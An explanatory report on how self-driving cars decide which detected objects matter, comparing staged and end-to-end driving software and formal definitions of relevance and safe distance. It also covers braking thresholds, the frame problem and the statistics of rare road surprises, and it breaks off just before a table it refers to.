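# How self-driving cars judge what is relevant, why they misjudge it, and what rate of injury is acceptable

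## How a self-driving car selects what to respond to

A self-driving car is a car whose software does all the driving within set conditions, with no human expected to take over. These conditions are the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which a company has designed the car or a regulator has approved it. Engineers call them the operational design domain, but this report calls them operating conditions. A self-driving car that carries paying riders is a robotaxi. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, runs robotaxis in several American cities, as do Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and the carmaker Tesla.

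A self-driving car's sensors detect far more than the car needs to respond to. A relevant object is an object, person, sign or signal that should change what the car does. Relevance estimation means judging which perceived things matter to the car's next action, and how much. In some software, a programmer has written this judgment as a separate step. In most, it is spread across many parts of the program, and in some, no one has written it down.

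Suppose a robotaxi turns into a street beside a primary school at ten past three, at 25 miles an hour. There are twelve parked cars, four moving ones, a delivery van, a stopped school bus, two cyclists, a crossing guard, three parents, four children, a dog and a traffic cone, which makes thirty objects. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) cites a figure of up to thirty objects detected by a car's own sensors in dense traffic. The car can safely ignore most of them, but not the guard, the bus or one of the children, a boy with a football who is standing behind the van with only his head and one shoulder in view. The street is within the car's operating conditions on a clear afternoon, but an hour of snow would put it outside them if the company has cleared the car for dry roads only.

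### From the sensors to the steering

The older approach to driving software divides it into successive stages: sensing, detection, classification, tracking, prediction, planning and control. Robotaxi companies publish almost none of their code, so the individual settings are easiest to see in two open-source projects, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. Both show the kind of choice developers must make at each stage, though neither is evidence of what a commercial fleet runs in 2026.

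*The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) explains that a self-driving car's sensors miss things because their range and fidelity are limited, objects block one another, and the street changes before the computer has processed a reading. The van hides most of the boy, and no later stage can recover what never reached a sensor. Software can still keep track of the areas the sensors can't see. Autoware's *Perception Component Reference Implementation Design* includes a grid that marks areas with no information, from which something might jump out. The software then deliberately discards data for the first time. As Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes, it keeps only the laser points inside a region of interest on its map, which removes most of the buildings and trees before the detector runs. This saves a great deal of computation, but it would also remove a child on a front lawn outside the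 region until she crossed the boundary.

The detector is a neural network that draws boxes around likely objects and gives each box a score. In Autoware's *lidar_centerpoint*, a detector for lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), the software ignores any object that scores below 0.4 by default. According to the documentation, the score is the network's classification confidence and not a probability, so a score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance that a child is there. If the visible part of the boy scores 0.35 and no other detector picks him up, the later stages of the software receive no record of him. This is a miss, or false negative, which means treating a relevant thing as irrelevant or not perceiving it. An engineer can lower the threshold to include him, but the software will then accept other weak detections too, perhaps a cloud of steam from a manhole. If the car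 brakes for steam, that is a false alarm, or false positive. With a given detector, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Autoware's designers prioritise different errors in different detectors. They plan a high threshold for a camera-only detector, to limit false alarms, and they offer a supplementary detector with a finer grid for pedestrians and cyclists, although it reaches only 30 to 50 metres, compared with 90 to 120 for the main one.

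Classification gives an object a label from a fixed list, but an object that fits no label can still be taken into account. According to Autoware's *Reference implementation*, the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, receives obstacle points as well as recognised moving objects, so the cone in the school street can reach it as obstacle points. The planner has no forecast of how such an object will behave. This hardly matters for a cone, but one of the parents has come from the school fair in an inflatable dinosaur suit. If the detector cannot classify her as a pedestrian, the car may steer around her present position without predicting that she will step off the kerb. This is an edge case, a situation so rare that the software was not adequately trained or tested on it.

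Tracking links detections from one moment to the next. In Autoware, it also keeps following an object when the detector briefly loses it. This helps with the cyclists, who have been in view for some time, but does little for a boy who has just emerged from behind a van. He has no track yet, and the software needs several readings to estimate his speed and heading well.

At the prediction stage, Apollo explicitly sorts obstacles by giving each a priority of ignore, normal or caution, based partly on whether it lies inside a "scan box", a rectangle centred on the car. This priority determines how much computing the obstacle gets. *Prediction Evaluator*, a guide to this part of the code, describes a model of how pedestrians influence one another's paths, which Apollo uses only for pedestrians at caution level. If the software ranks a child too low, it forecasts the child's movement more crudely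 or not at all.

Zoox leaves more of this selection to learning. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* (2024 or earlier) describes software that draws the scene from above as an image with about 60 layers. A neural network works out from this image which distances and relationships between road users matter. It predicts a range of possible paths for every moving thing, up to about 8 seconds ahead, and updates them every tenth of a second. Engineers don't have to write rules for which parked cars matter, but people still choose the layers. One engineer gives the example of a layer that marks whether a pedestrian is holding a phone. If no layer records a football, the network cannot learn that a child may follow it into the road.

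The planner uses these forecasts to choose a path. Autoware plans 5 seconds ahead and requires 10 seconds of prediction for each object. Roff describes this type of planning as a choice from a finite set of actions under uncertainty, and notes that the exact calculation often takes too much computation, so engineers simplify it and give up any guarantee of finding the best answer. Simplifying can mean leaving out manoeuvres. If the planner never considers crossing the centre line to pass the van, the robotaxi waits behind it, and conditions in the oncoming lane don't affect what the car does. Relevance therefore depends partly on what the planner can do, and Lusvarghi and colleagues accordingly measure an object's relevance by how far it shifts the planned path.

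The control stage converts the planned path into steering, braking and acceleration. It discards little information, though a manufacturer may add a final check before this stage.

### Networks trained end to end

Tesla no longer uses separate stages. In his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, the company's head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), describes one large network that takes in camera video, navigation, the car's own motion and sound, and produces the next steering and acceleration. In his rough illustration, about two billion units of input go in and two come out. No program has to list the objects around the car and discard the irrelevant ones, because the selection exists only in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him explaining that the training signal runs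 from the controls all the way back to the sensor inputs, so the driving result shapes every part of the network.

Elluswamy argues for this design on the grounds that a staged system loses information between stages. In an earlier talk he showed a car waiting for chickens to cross, and argued that the cue lay in how the birds moved their legs. A staged system would need a detector for chicken legs and a predictor that used its output. Similarly, a system that passes on the boy only as a box with a label and a speed can't convey that he has just shifted his weight forward. This is a good argument that a network can use such cues, but a few clips chosen by Tesla are weak evidence that its network does, because they don't show how often it missed them.

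Elluswamy also acknowledges that, among two billion inputs, a network can find many patterns that coincide with braking but are unrelated to the reason for it. His example is shaking tree branches. By the school, a network might learn to slow down for the guard's bright vest instead of for children. It would drive well while the guard was there, but might not slow down for children when the guard was absent.

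Tesla's remedy is to have the network also produce readable outputs, such as detected vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries or a description in words. Engineers can attach these outputs during training and remove them in the car. When the car does something wrong, they look for where the network's representation of the scene went wrong. A readout that includes the boy shows that the network holds information about him, but not whether the steering depended on that information. Finding that out would require a counterfactual test, in which engineers remove the boy from the scene, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the drive changes.

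Waymo's design falls between the two. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the company has merged many specialised modules into fewer, larger models, so that the system learns what is relevant from data "rather than brittle human priors". But the company rejects pure end-to-end driving as too opaque. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of the model pass each other embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers with no fixed meaning for a human reader, and the training signal flows through the whole model. The model also produces explicit representations of objects and road features, which other software can check.

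Waymo's model also divides the work by speed. A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data. A slower one, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, supplies hints about meaning. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control. In its example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the slow component can still signal that the car should turn around. Under this division, the slow component would handle the guard's raised palm, and the fast one would handle the boy once he runs.

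Waymo and Zoox each add a system that checks the chosen path. If the checker relies on the main system's perception, it cannot reject a path that would hit a boy whom the main system missed. The Next Web (2026) reports that Zoox's collision checker runs its own perception. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but in its 2025 description the main model supplies signals for validation, which suggests that the two share at least some perception data.

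These accounts come from the makers, who each have a product to defend. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends also favour its head start, and that its dispute with Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which all build end-to-end systems, remains unsettled. The accounts also go out of date quickly. In EVWire's *Tesla TSLA Q1 2026 earnings call full transcript* (2026), Tesla promised a complete overhaul of its software architecture by early 2027 at the latest. The designs also differ less sharply than the companies' arguments suggest, because a network inside Zoox's staged system learns which distances matter and Tesla's single network can output a list of vehicles.

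### Three ways of failing

The robotaxi can fail to detect the boy, either because the van blocks its view or because a threshold filters out the detection. It can detect him but wrongly predict what he is about to do. It can also predict his movement correctly and still choose the wrong action.

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. In a filing with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behaviour, which its software could make at speeds over 40 miles an hour. The software had to detect the car to make a prediction about it, so a better sensor would probably not have helped. The same kind of misreading would occur in the school street if the software tracked a boy perfectly but wrongly predicted that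 he would stay on the kerb, or if it mistook a school bus for a parked one.

Misreading can also make a car respond too much, which can endanger people as well as annoy passengers. Another Zoox filing with NHTSA describes a crash in San Francisco in April 2024 involving a test vehicle with a safety driver aboard. A motorcycle riding between lanes approached quickly from behind. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked harder than necessary, and the motorcycle rear-ended the vehicle.

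The software can select the wrong action even when its facts are correct. In Elluswamy's example, a car can drive through a large puddle or go around it in the oncoming lane, and the choice depends on how the software weighs the puddle against the lane. Beside the school, the software might correctly predict that the boy will run, then swerve towards a cyclist when braking would have been enough.

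In staged software, an investigator can often tell these failures apart by checking the logs for whether the boy was on the object list and what path the software forecast for him. The failures are harder to tell apart in a single network. Elluswamy showed a clip in which an older version of Tesla's software passed too close to someone walking a dog at night, and the human driver intervened. In a simulated replay, a newer version leaves more room. The clip doesn't show whether the old network failed to pick out the pedestrian, expected the pedestrian to keep still, or accepted too small a gap.

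The type of failure also determines whether a human can help. Remote assistance staff answer a car's questions or suggest actions from a distance, without steering it. In Scale's *How Zoox Builds Autonomous Vehicles from the Wheels Up*, Zoox describes its version as a way for the system to request help when it cannot handle a situation. If the van blocks the lane and the guard's gestures are ambiguous, the robotaxi can stop and request help. But it does so only if its software registers uncertainty, so it won't request help when the boy falls below the detection threshold or when it makes a confident but wrong forecast.

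Some danger would remain even if every stage worked. According to an essay in The Conversation, a car going faster than walking pace cannot avoid a child who runs into the road at the last second. Ignoring any delay before the brakes act, stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. With hard braking on a dry road, about 7 metres per second squared, a car needs roughly 9 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and 3 metres from 15. If a child steps out 6 metres ahead, the slower car can stop in time, but the faster one hits the child at about 14 miles an hour. The risk that remains after all safety measures have been applied is called the residual risk. A company can reduce it further by making its cars drive more slowly past schools, though journeys would take longer.

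Zoox sets a target for overall risk. In its safety case, which appears in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company acknowledges that a measure based on severity and likelihood does not adequately cover rare emergencies. It therefore also simulates such emergencies and requires the robotaxi to do at least as well in them as a nominal human driver. The Next Web notes that Zoox does not disclose its fleet's current figure for overall risk.

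## Definitions of a relevant object and the cost of misjudging it

To count a car's misses, an engineer must first decide which of the thirty objects in the school street the car needed to detect. Public test datasets mostly use rules of thumb, and *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) lists several. The KITTI dataset scores only objects above a certain height in the camera image, and nuScenes sets a maximum distance for each class of object. A distance limit includes or excludes a child 60 metres away whether or not the car is driving towards her. Researchers have proposed better-justified definitions, but these can select different objects in the same street.

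### Collisions and safe actions

By the most intuitive definition, an object is relevant if failing to detect it could lead to a collision. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023) turn this definition into a score in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*. They subtract the car's velocity from the object's, which lets them treat the car as standing still, and extend the object's path in a straight line. They then calculate the object's current distance from the car, the closest it would come, and how long it would take to get there. An object scores higher when these values make it more likely that the car will have to respond to it.

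Suppose the boy with the football has come out from behind the van and is 20 metres ahead of the robotaxi and 3 metres to one side of its path. If he stands still, the robotaxi, travelling at 25 miles an hour, will pass him in 1.8 seconds at a distance of 3 metres. If he walks towards its path at 1.7 metres per second, the closest distance is almost zero. The calculation assumes that both keep their present velocity, so it gives the same result for a standing boy who is about to run as for one who will stay put.

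Ceccarelli and Montecchi also weigh false alarms, because a detector that reported objects everywhere would never miss one but would keep interrupting the drive. They scored nine detectors on nuScenes, and in several settings the top detector in the standard ranking was not the best by their measures. The definition of a relevant object can therefore change which detector a company prefers.

Mori and colleagues consider the worst case instead of assuming that objects move in a straight line. They call an object irrelevant only if nothing it could physically do would limit which actions the car can safely take.

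For a vehicle ahead, the test works as follows. A robotaxi drives at speed v behind a car at speed u, with a gap g between their bumpers, and the car ahead brakes without warning. During its response time ρ, the robotaxi has not yet reacted, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a rate a. It covers vρ + ½aρ² in that time and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b, the deceleration it can count on, and needs a further (v + aρ)² / 2b to stop. The car ahead brakes at B and stops after u² / 2B. If B is larger than b, the gap is smallest either at the outset or when both have stopped. The car ahead is therefore irrelevant if

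g + u² / 2B > vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

and relevant otherwise.

Mori and colleagues set both a and B at 10 metres per second squared, roughly the limit of tyre grip. They set b at 7 and the response time at 1.5 seconds, a common figure for a surprised human driver. If both vehicles are doing 67 miles an hour (30 metres per second), the robotaxi covers 56 metres before it brakes and 145 metres while braking, 201 in total. The car ahead stops in 45 metres, so it is relevant whenever the gap is less than about 156 metres.

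Much of that distance comes from assuming that the robotaxi accelerates as hard as its tyres allow before it reacts. Few cars could do this at such a speed. With an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, which Mori and colleagues use elsewhere as the acceleration a vehicle can reliably achieve, the distance falls to 68 metres. They accept the exaggeration because the definition is meant for testing perception. A test that wrongly treats an object as irrelevant will overlook a failure to detect it, whereas wrongly treating an object as relevant only makes the test stricter.

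They apply the same reasoning in other directions. German traffic law forbids drivers to impede others needlessly, so a vehicle behind is relevant if it would have to react to the self-driving car braking hard. The motorcycle that ran into the back of Zoox's test vehicle in San Francisco would have counted as relevant. Objects ahead can be relevant at distances of up to about 250 metres, and in other cases up to 400, but the sensors in a dataset made specifically for motorway driving reach only 250.

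*SURE-Val* (Storms, Mori and Peters, 2023) extends the method to cities by adding junctions and cases where the car moves into the oncoming lane to pass a stationary object. While a car passes a parked van, an oncoming vehicle can be relevant from hundreds of metres away. The practical trial left out this manoeuvre because the dataset did not record whether the car intended to pass anything. The remaining criteria excluded only 10% of the objects around the car, and a motion-prediction network did no worse without those objects. At that rate, the robotaxi in the school street would still have to consider twenty-seven of its thirty objects.

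### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes about other people

A car that prepared for everything other drivers could physically do would make little progress in traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore starts from what a driver may reasonably expect of others. Its model, developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and expresses the legal duty of care as formulas. A car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where it cannot see, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. RSS is designed to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but the car may still be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it.

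The safe distance behind another car follows from the physics above:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) gives a more detailed derivation and corrects a small error in the original.

Mori and colleagues took their rule for a vehicle ahead from the same idea. The two rules differ in their numbers, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set. Suppose a regulator sets a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, braking of at least 7 by the robotaxi and braking of at most 8 by the car ahead. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the robotaxi covers 15 metres before braking and 69 while braking, and the car ahead stops in 56. The safe distance is about 28 metres, compared with 156 under the assumptions of Mori and colleagues.

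The shorter distance is safe only if the car ahead brakes no harder than the regulator assumed. If it brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops in 45 metres, and in the worst case the robotaxi hits it at about 28 miles an hour. A regulator could guard against this by raising B, which would lengthen the required gap. As B grows without limit, the formula treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in this example rises to 84 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that extreme because traffic could not flow normally.

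Under these assumptions, the car behind provably never hits the car ahead if it follows the braking rule. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, it must start braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The cars cannot collide while the gap is safe, and the formula guarantees that they don't collide while the car behind is responding. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. The software can also calculate a separate limit for each nearby vehicle and obey the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a machine-checked proof for motion along the road, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

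The proof assumes that the car ahead will not reverse and that oncoming drivers will also brake. Mori and colleagues do not make the second assumption. Crashes would be eliminated only if everyone followed the rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also points out that RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) supports the approach but says the guarantee covers only the next one or two seconds.

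These assumptions are hardest to defend for pedestrians. In one example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a pedestrian standing on a residential street could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, covering 25 centimetres, and then stop within another 25. The car therefore has to stay only half a metre away. But a boy chasing a football won't stop after 50 centimetres. If the robotaxi hits him, it may still have followed every rule, because the proof covers who is responsible for a collision, not whether anyone gets hurt.

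### Relevance to a strategy and to expected utility

Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, extends relevance from objects to everything a car observes, knows or might believe. A combination of these is relevant if leaving out any part of it would make the car less successful. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing must know whether people want to cross, but it can ignore the colour of their shirts. It can also ignore how many people there are, unless one of its goals is to save time. The size of the group then matters because it affects how long the car will wait and whether a detour is worthwhile.

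Rakow is right to consider combinations of objects, because a test that removes one object at a time can miss objects that matter. Suppose the crossing guard raises her palm and also holds up a stop sign. If the robotaxi would still wait with either one removed, but not with both removed, the test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

The definition is harder to apply than a distance formula because designers must first supply a model of the world and decide which things the car can have beliefs about. Rakow intends the method for early design, with simple models, and leaves to later work how the car copes with things the model omits.

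In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) treat relevance as a matter of degree. They assume a planner that gives every outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The more a perception error makes the truly best action look worse compared with the alternatives, the more the error matters.

In their example, a car 2 metres wide drives down the middle of a road 6 metres wide, and a traffic cone stands between 2 and 3 metres to the left of the centre line. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10 and braking hard has a utility of −5. Driving on is better by 5 points, because the car will miss the cone. But if the software places the cone within a metre to the left of the centre line, driving on seems to have a utility of −10, and braking looks better by 5 points. This 2-metre error makes the car brake unnecessarily.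 Placing the cone between 2 and 3 metres to the right would have been a 5-metre error, but it would not have changed the decision, because driving on would still have looked better by 5 points.

This also counts against measuring relevance by how far an object shifts the planned path, as Lusvarghi and colleagues do in their counterfactual approach. Li and Yang describe a car that makes a long detour around a cone that isn't there, and another that swerves only slightly and hits a real one. The detour shifts the path more, but the collision does more damage.

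Distance can also be a misleading guide to how serious a missed detection is. Li and Yang removed a stationary vehicle from the perception data of a car that was travelling at 14 metres per second and needed about 30 metres to stop. Their measure rated the miss as worst when the vehicle was 30 metres away, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have hit it even after detecting it. Two earlier measures rated the miss as worst when the vehicle was closest.

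This result makes sense only if all collisions are equally bad. At 20 metres, a car that braked would still hit the obstacle, but at roughly 9 metres per second instead of 14, and that difference could decide whether a pedestrian survives. If the planner's utility depended on impact speed, missing the closer obstacle should count for more. Li and Yang acknowledge that their scores depend on the planner and say that engineers must verify it first. Otherwise, if the planner's utility gave too little weight to hitting a child, failing to see the child would be scored as unimportant.

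### When the car should brake

The same reasoning gives a rule for deciding when to brake. Let p be the probability that an object matters, meaning that harm will follow unless the car brakes. Let C be the cost of braking, H the harm if the car drives on and the object matters, and R the harm that remains even if it brakes. The expected loss is pH if the car drives on and C + pR if it brakes. Braking is better when pH is greater than C + pR, which means when

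p > C / (H − R)

The action threshold is therefore the cost of braking divided by the harm that braking would avert. C includes discomfort, delay and any injuries that the braking causes. For the cone, C is 5, H is 10 and R is 0, so the car should brake if the probability of hitting the cone is above 0.5. This assumes that braking costs the same whether or not it was needed. If only needless braking counts as a cost, the threshold becomes C / (C + H − R), or one third for the cone. The two thresholds are almost equal when the harm averted is much greater than the cost of braking.

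The harm is much greater if the object is a child. If braking averts 1,000 times as much harm as it causes, the threshold is a 0.001 probability of danger, so the car should brake even when it is 99.8% sure there is no danger. Autoware's cut-off of 0.4 doesn't imply a ratio of harms, because its detector's scores are not probabilities.

To illustrate the errors, suppose the software accurately estimates the probability that each of 11,100 objects near the kerb matters. It gives 10,000 of them a probability of 0.0002, 1,000 a probability of 0.01, and 100 a probability of 0.6. On average, 2, 10 and 60 objects in these groups matter, or 72 in all. In the table, each time the car brakes counts as one unit of loss, and braking is assumed to prevent all the harm.

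| When the car brakes | False alarms | Misses | Total loss if harm is 2 units | Total loss if harm is 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 72 | 144 | 72,000 |
| p above 0.5 | 40 | 12 | 124 | 12,100 |
| p above 0.001 | 1,030 | 2 | 1,104 | 3,100 |
| Always | 11,028 | 0 | 11,100 | 11,100 |

The threshold of 0.5 gives the lowest loss when the harm is twice the cost, and 0.001 gives the lowest loss when the harm is 1,000 times the cost. Neither removes both kinds of error. Among the 100 objects with a probability of 0.6, 60 matter and 40 do not, but the software cannot tell them apart, so any threshold treats them alike. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the car needs information that separates the 60 from the 40, such as from a better view.

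The car can also choose a milder action. Easing off the accelerator has smaller drawbacks than braking hard, so if it prevents much of the same harm, it can be justified even when the danger is too unlikely to justify an emergency stop.

### A parked van that may hide a child

Storms and colleagues observe that the existing definitions of relevance give different results and that nobody has yet reconciled the formal ones with those that depend on a particular planner. The definitions differ, for example, on the delivery van outside the school. Suppose the boy is now completely hidden behind it.

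Ceccarelli and Montecchi's score gives the van some weight because the robotaxi will pass close to it. The boy gets none because the score counts only objects in the car's line of sight. The van would get the same weight if there were a solid wall behind it instead of the boy.

The worst-case test of Mori and colleagues counts the van as relevant from a long way off, because by their figures a robotaxi at 25 miles an hour may need 77 metres to stop, and the test does not use a map to establish that the van is outside the robotaxi's lane. But the test treats the van only as something the robotaxi might hit. It considers each object separately in relation to the car, so it does not account for one object hiding another. The boy would easily count as relevant if he were in the data, but nuScenes, the dataset on which Storms and colleagues ran their trial, includes only objects that a sensor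 has picked up.

Under Rakow's definition, the van can be relevant because of what it hides. The observation that it blocks the view, combined with the knowledge that children run out near schools, is relevant if the robotaxi would drive less successfully without this information. This holds only if the designers included unseen children among the things the car can have beliefs about.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address the problem in RSS with the example of a child behind a parked car. They do not accept "but I couldn't see him" as a sufficient excuse, since a careful driver would have allowed for the possibility of a hidden child. They also refuse to assume that every hidden space contains the worst possible road user, because the car would then drive far too defensively. Someone therefore has to decide how fast a hidden child might reasonably run, and that speed determines how fast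 the robotaxi may pass the van.

Under expected utility, whether the robotaxi should slow down depends on the probability that a child is behind the van. Slowing from 25 to 15 miles an hour over the 40 metres before the van adds about 2.4 seconds to the trip. Suppose that a child runs out from behind one such van in 10,000, that slowing down would prevent the injury, and that delay is the only drawback. The robotaxi should then slow down if the injury is worse than 10,000 delays of 2.4 seconds, which add up to less than seven hours of one passenger's time. Almost anyone would agree that it is. Even at one van in ten million, the delays would add up to only about nine months. But the planner can make this calculation only if its description of the scene allows for a child whom no sensor has detected. If it doesn't, the probability it uses is zero, and the robotaxi passes the van at 25 miles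 an hour however much weight its designers have given to a child's life.

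## Arguments that no list of relevant things can be complete

The robotaxi's designers can add hidden children to the list of things its planner considers, but a ladder might still slide off the van's roof, or the boy's football might roll out without him. However many things the designers add, the car may meet one they left out. Some philosophers and engineers argue that no such list can be complete. The oldest version of the argument comes from attempts to make robots reason in formal logic.

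### The frame problem

In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified a difficulty in describing the effects of actions in logic, which they called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a program paints a red box blue and then carries it into the garden. It can't conclude from these rules alone that the box is still blue, because neither rules out that moving the box changed its colour. The programmer has to add a statement that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting an object doesn't change its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties need nearly 100,000.

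Logicians have largely solved the frame problem in this narrow form. They let a program assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise, and they use logics in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion.

Philosophers have since given the same name to a wider problem. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), imagines a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, listing thousands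 of implications to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

The third robot fails because it has to examine each implication to decide whether to ignore it. Dennett concludes that a robot must ignore most of what it knows without checking it item by item. He supposes that the second robot knows the exact probability of every detectable effect of its actions, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Even then, the robot has to find that fact among all the others in time. The rule for when to brake has the same limitation, because a planner can use it to act on a probability but not to choose which of the countless possible events to estimate a probability for.

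The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that trying to specify what is relevant in each context leads to an infinite regress. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, but the bare shelf matters more if it is cleaning the cupboard. The robot therefore has to recognise which context it is in. It does this from features that it has already selected as relevant, and that selection depends on a wider context, which the robot also has to recognise.

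A self-driving car avoids part of the problem because its neural network puts all its inputs through the same calculation instead of deducing consequences one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the frame problem owes much of its philosophical importance to the assumption that thinking means computing over stored representations, though some philosophers argue that it arises in networks too. Even so, the weights that worked for a network's training scenes may not work for a scene unlike any of them.

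Dennett describes an older technique with a similar weakness. The AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank wanted to give programs a stock of stereotyped situations, each with its own expectations and things to look out for. Dennett sees this as solving in advance the frame problems a program is likely to meet. Such programs did well when the world matched a stereotype or a variation the designers had anticipated. Otherwise they recovered badly from their mistakes, and the designers had to add a provision for the case that had gone wrong.

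### Whether a program can compute relevance

*Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards, 2012) calls the ability to pick out what matters "relevance realization" and argues that explaining it is a pervasive problem in cognitive science. In Vervaeke's account, an agent divides limited resources among competing goals by balancing opposing strategies, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones. A program could in principle do this, but *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can completely capture relevance realization.

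They distinguish small worlds, in which someone has precisely defined every problem, from the large world in which organisms live, where, they argue, nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter. Relevant features also have no essential property in common, so a program cannot define them by one. If it tries to calculate which features to consider, it must first choose features for that calculation, and so on without end. Finally, they argue that things can be relevant only to a being with goals of its own. Organisms have such goals because they must keep themselves alive, whereas a program has only the goals that people give it.

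The first premise is partly true of driving. The car has few possible actions, the traffic rules are written down, and the company can choose not to operate in snow. But the things that could affect the right action are much harder to list. Philip Koopman gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should let her cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding up a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Koopman also asks how a car would interpret a student with a large stop sign on his T-shirt.

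The second premise is true of some driving problems and false of others, and it is more convincing for signs and gestures than for obstacles. The definitions in the previous section give relevant objects a common property: they change what the car should do. For a solid object ahead, the car can test for this property with a formula based on distances and speeds, without knowing whether the object is a sofa or a cow. But the car has no such formula for deciding whether to check if a pole is loose.

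Engineers stop the regress by choosing the car's sensors, possible actions and training goals themselves. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can solve problems within a frame that people supply. If the frame does not fit, engineers can change it, or remote assistance staff can help. The safety of a robotaxi therefore depends partly on the people who support it.

The premise about goals seems to matter least. A robotaxi that brakes for a child only because its makers penalised collisions in training keeps the child just as safe as one with a goal of its own. Jaeger and colleagues also believe even bacteria can realise relevance, so that ability is clearly not enough for driving.

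Even if all the premises were true of driving, they would not show that self-driving cars must be dangerous. Jaeger and colleagues allow that algorithms can imitate relevance realization. They compare their argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, by which every sufficiently complicated formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. Such an argument can show that a program will misjudge some situation, but not whether a car will meet such a situation every thousand miles or every trillion. A review with the same title as the paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization*, also rejects the conclusion, arguing that the paper considers only classical notions of computation and that other architectures might solve the problem of relevance computationally. For road safety, though, the frequency of misjudgments matters more than whether relevance is computable.

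### How often surprises happen

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of surprise, and a car meets each kind once every ten million miles on average. It then meets a surprise every thousand miles on average. If engineers find and fix a hundred kinds, they remove 1% of the surprises, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1,000 miles to 1,010.

Koopman (2018) compares two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each met once in 100 million miles. A billion-mile test would reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers would fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each met once in 100 billion miles. The same test would reveal only about 1% of them, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. Koopman suspects that real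 traffic has a heavy tail, meaning that a great many kinds of rare event together create a risk too large to ignore. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that developers might then be unable to make a car safe simply by driving it, seeing it fail and fixing the fault.

Whether they can depends on how rare each kind is and how far they drive. If encounters are random, the share of kinds that a fleet has not met after M miles is e^(−M/T), where T is the average distance between encounters with the same kind. The table applies this formula to 200 million miles, which Waymo's fleet has passed. The calculation assumes that engineers notice every surprise and that every fix works.

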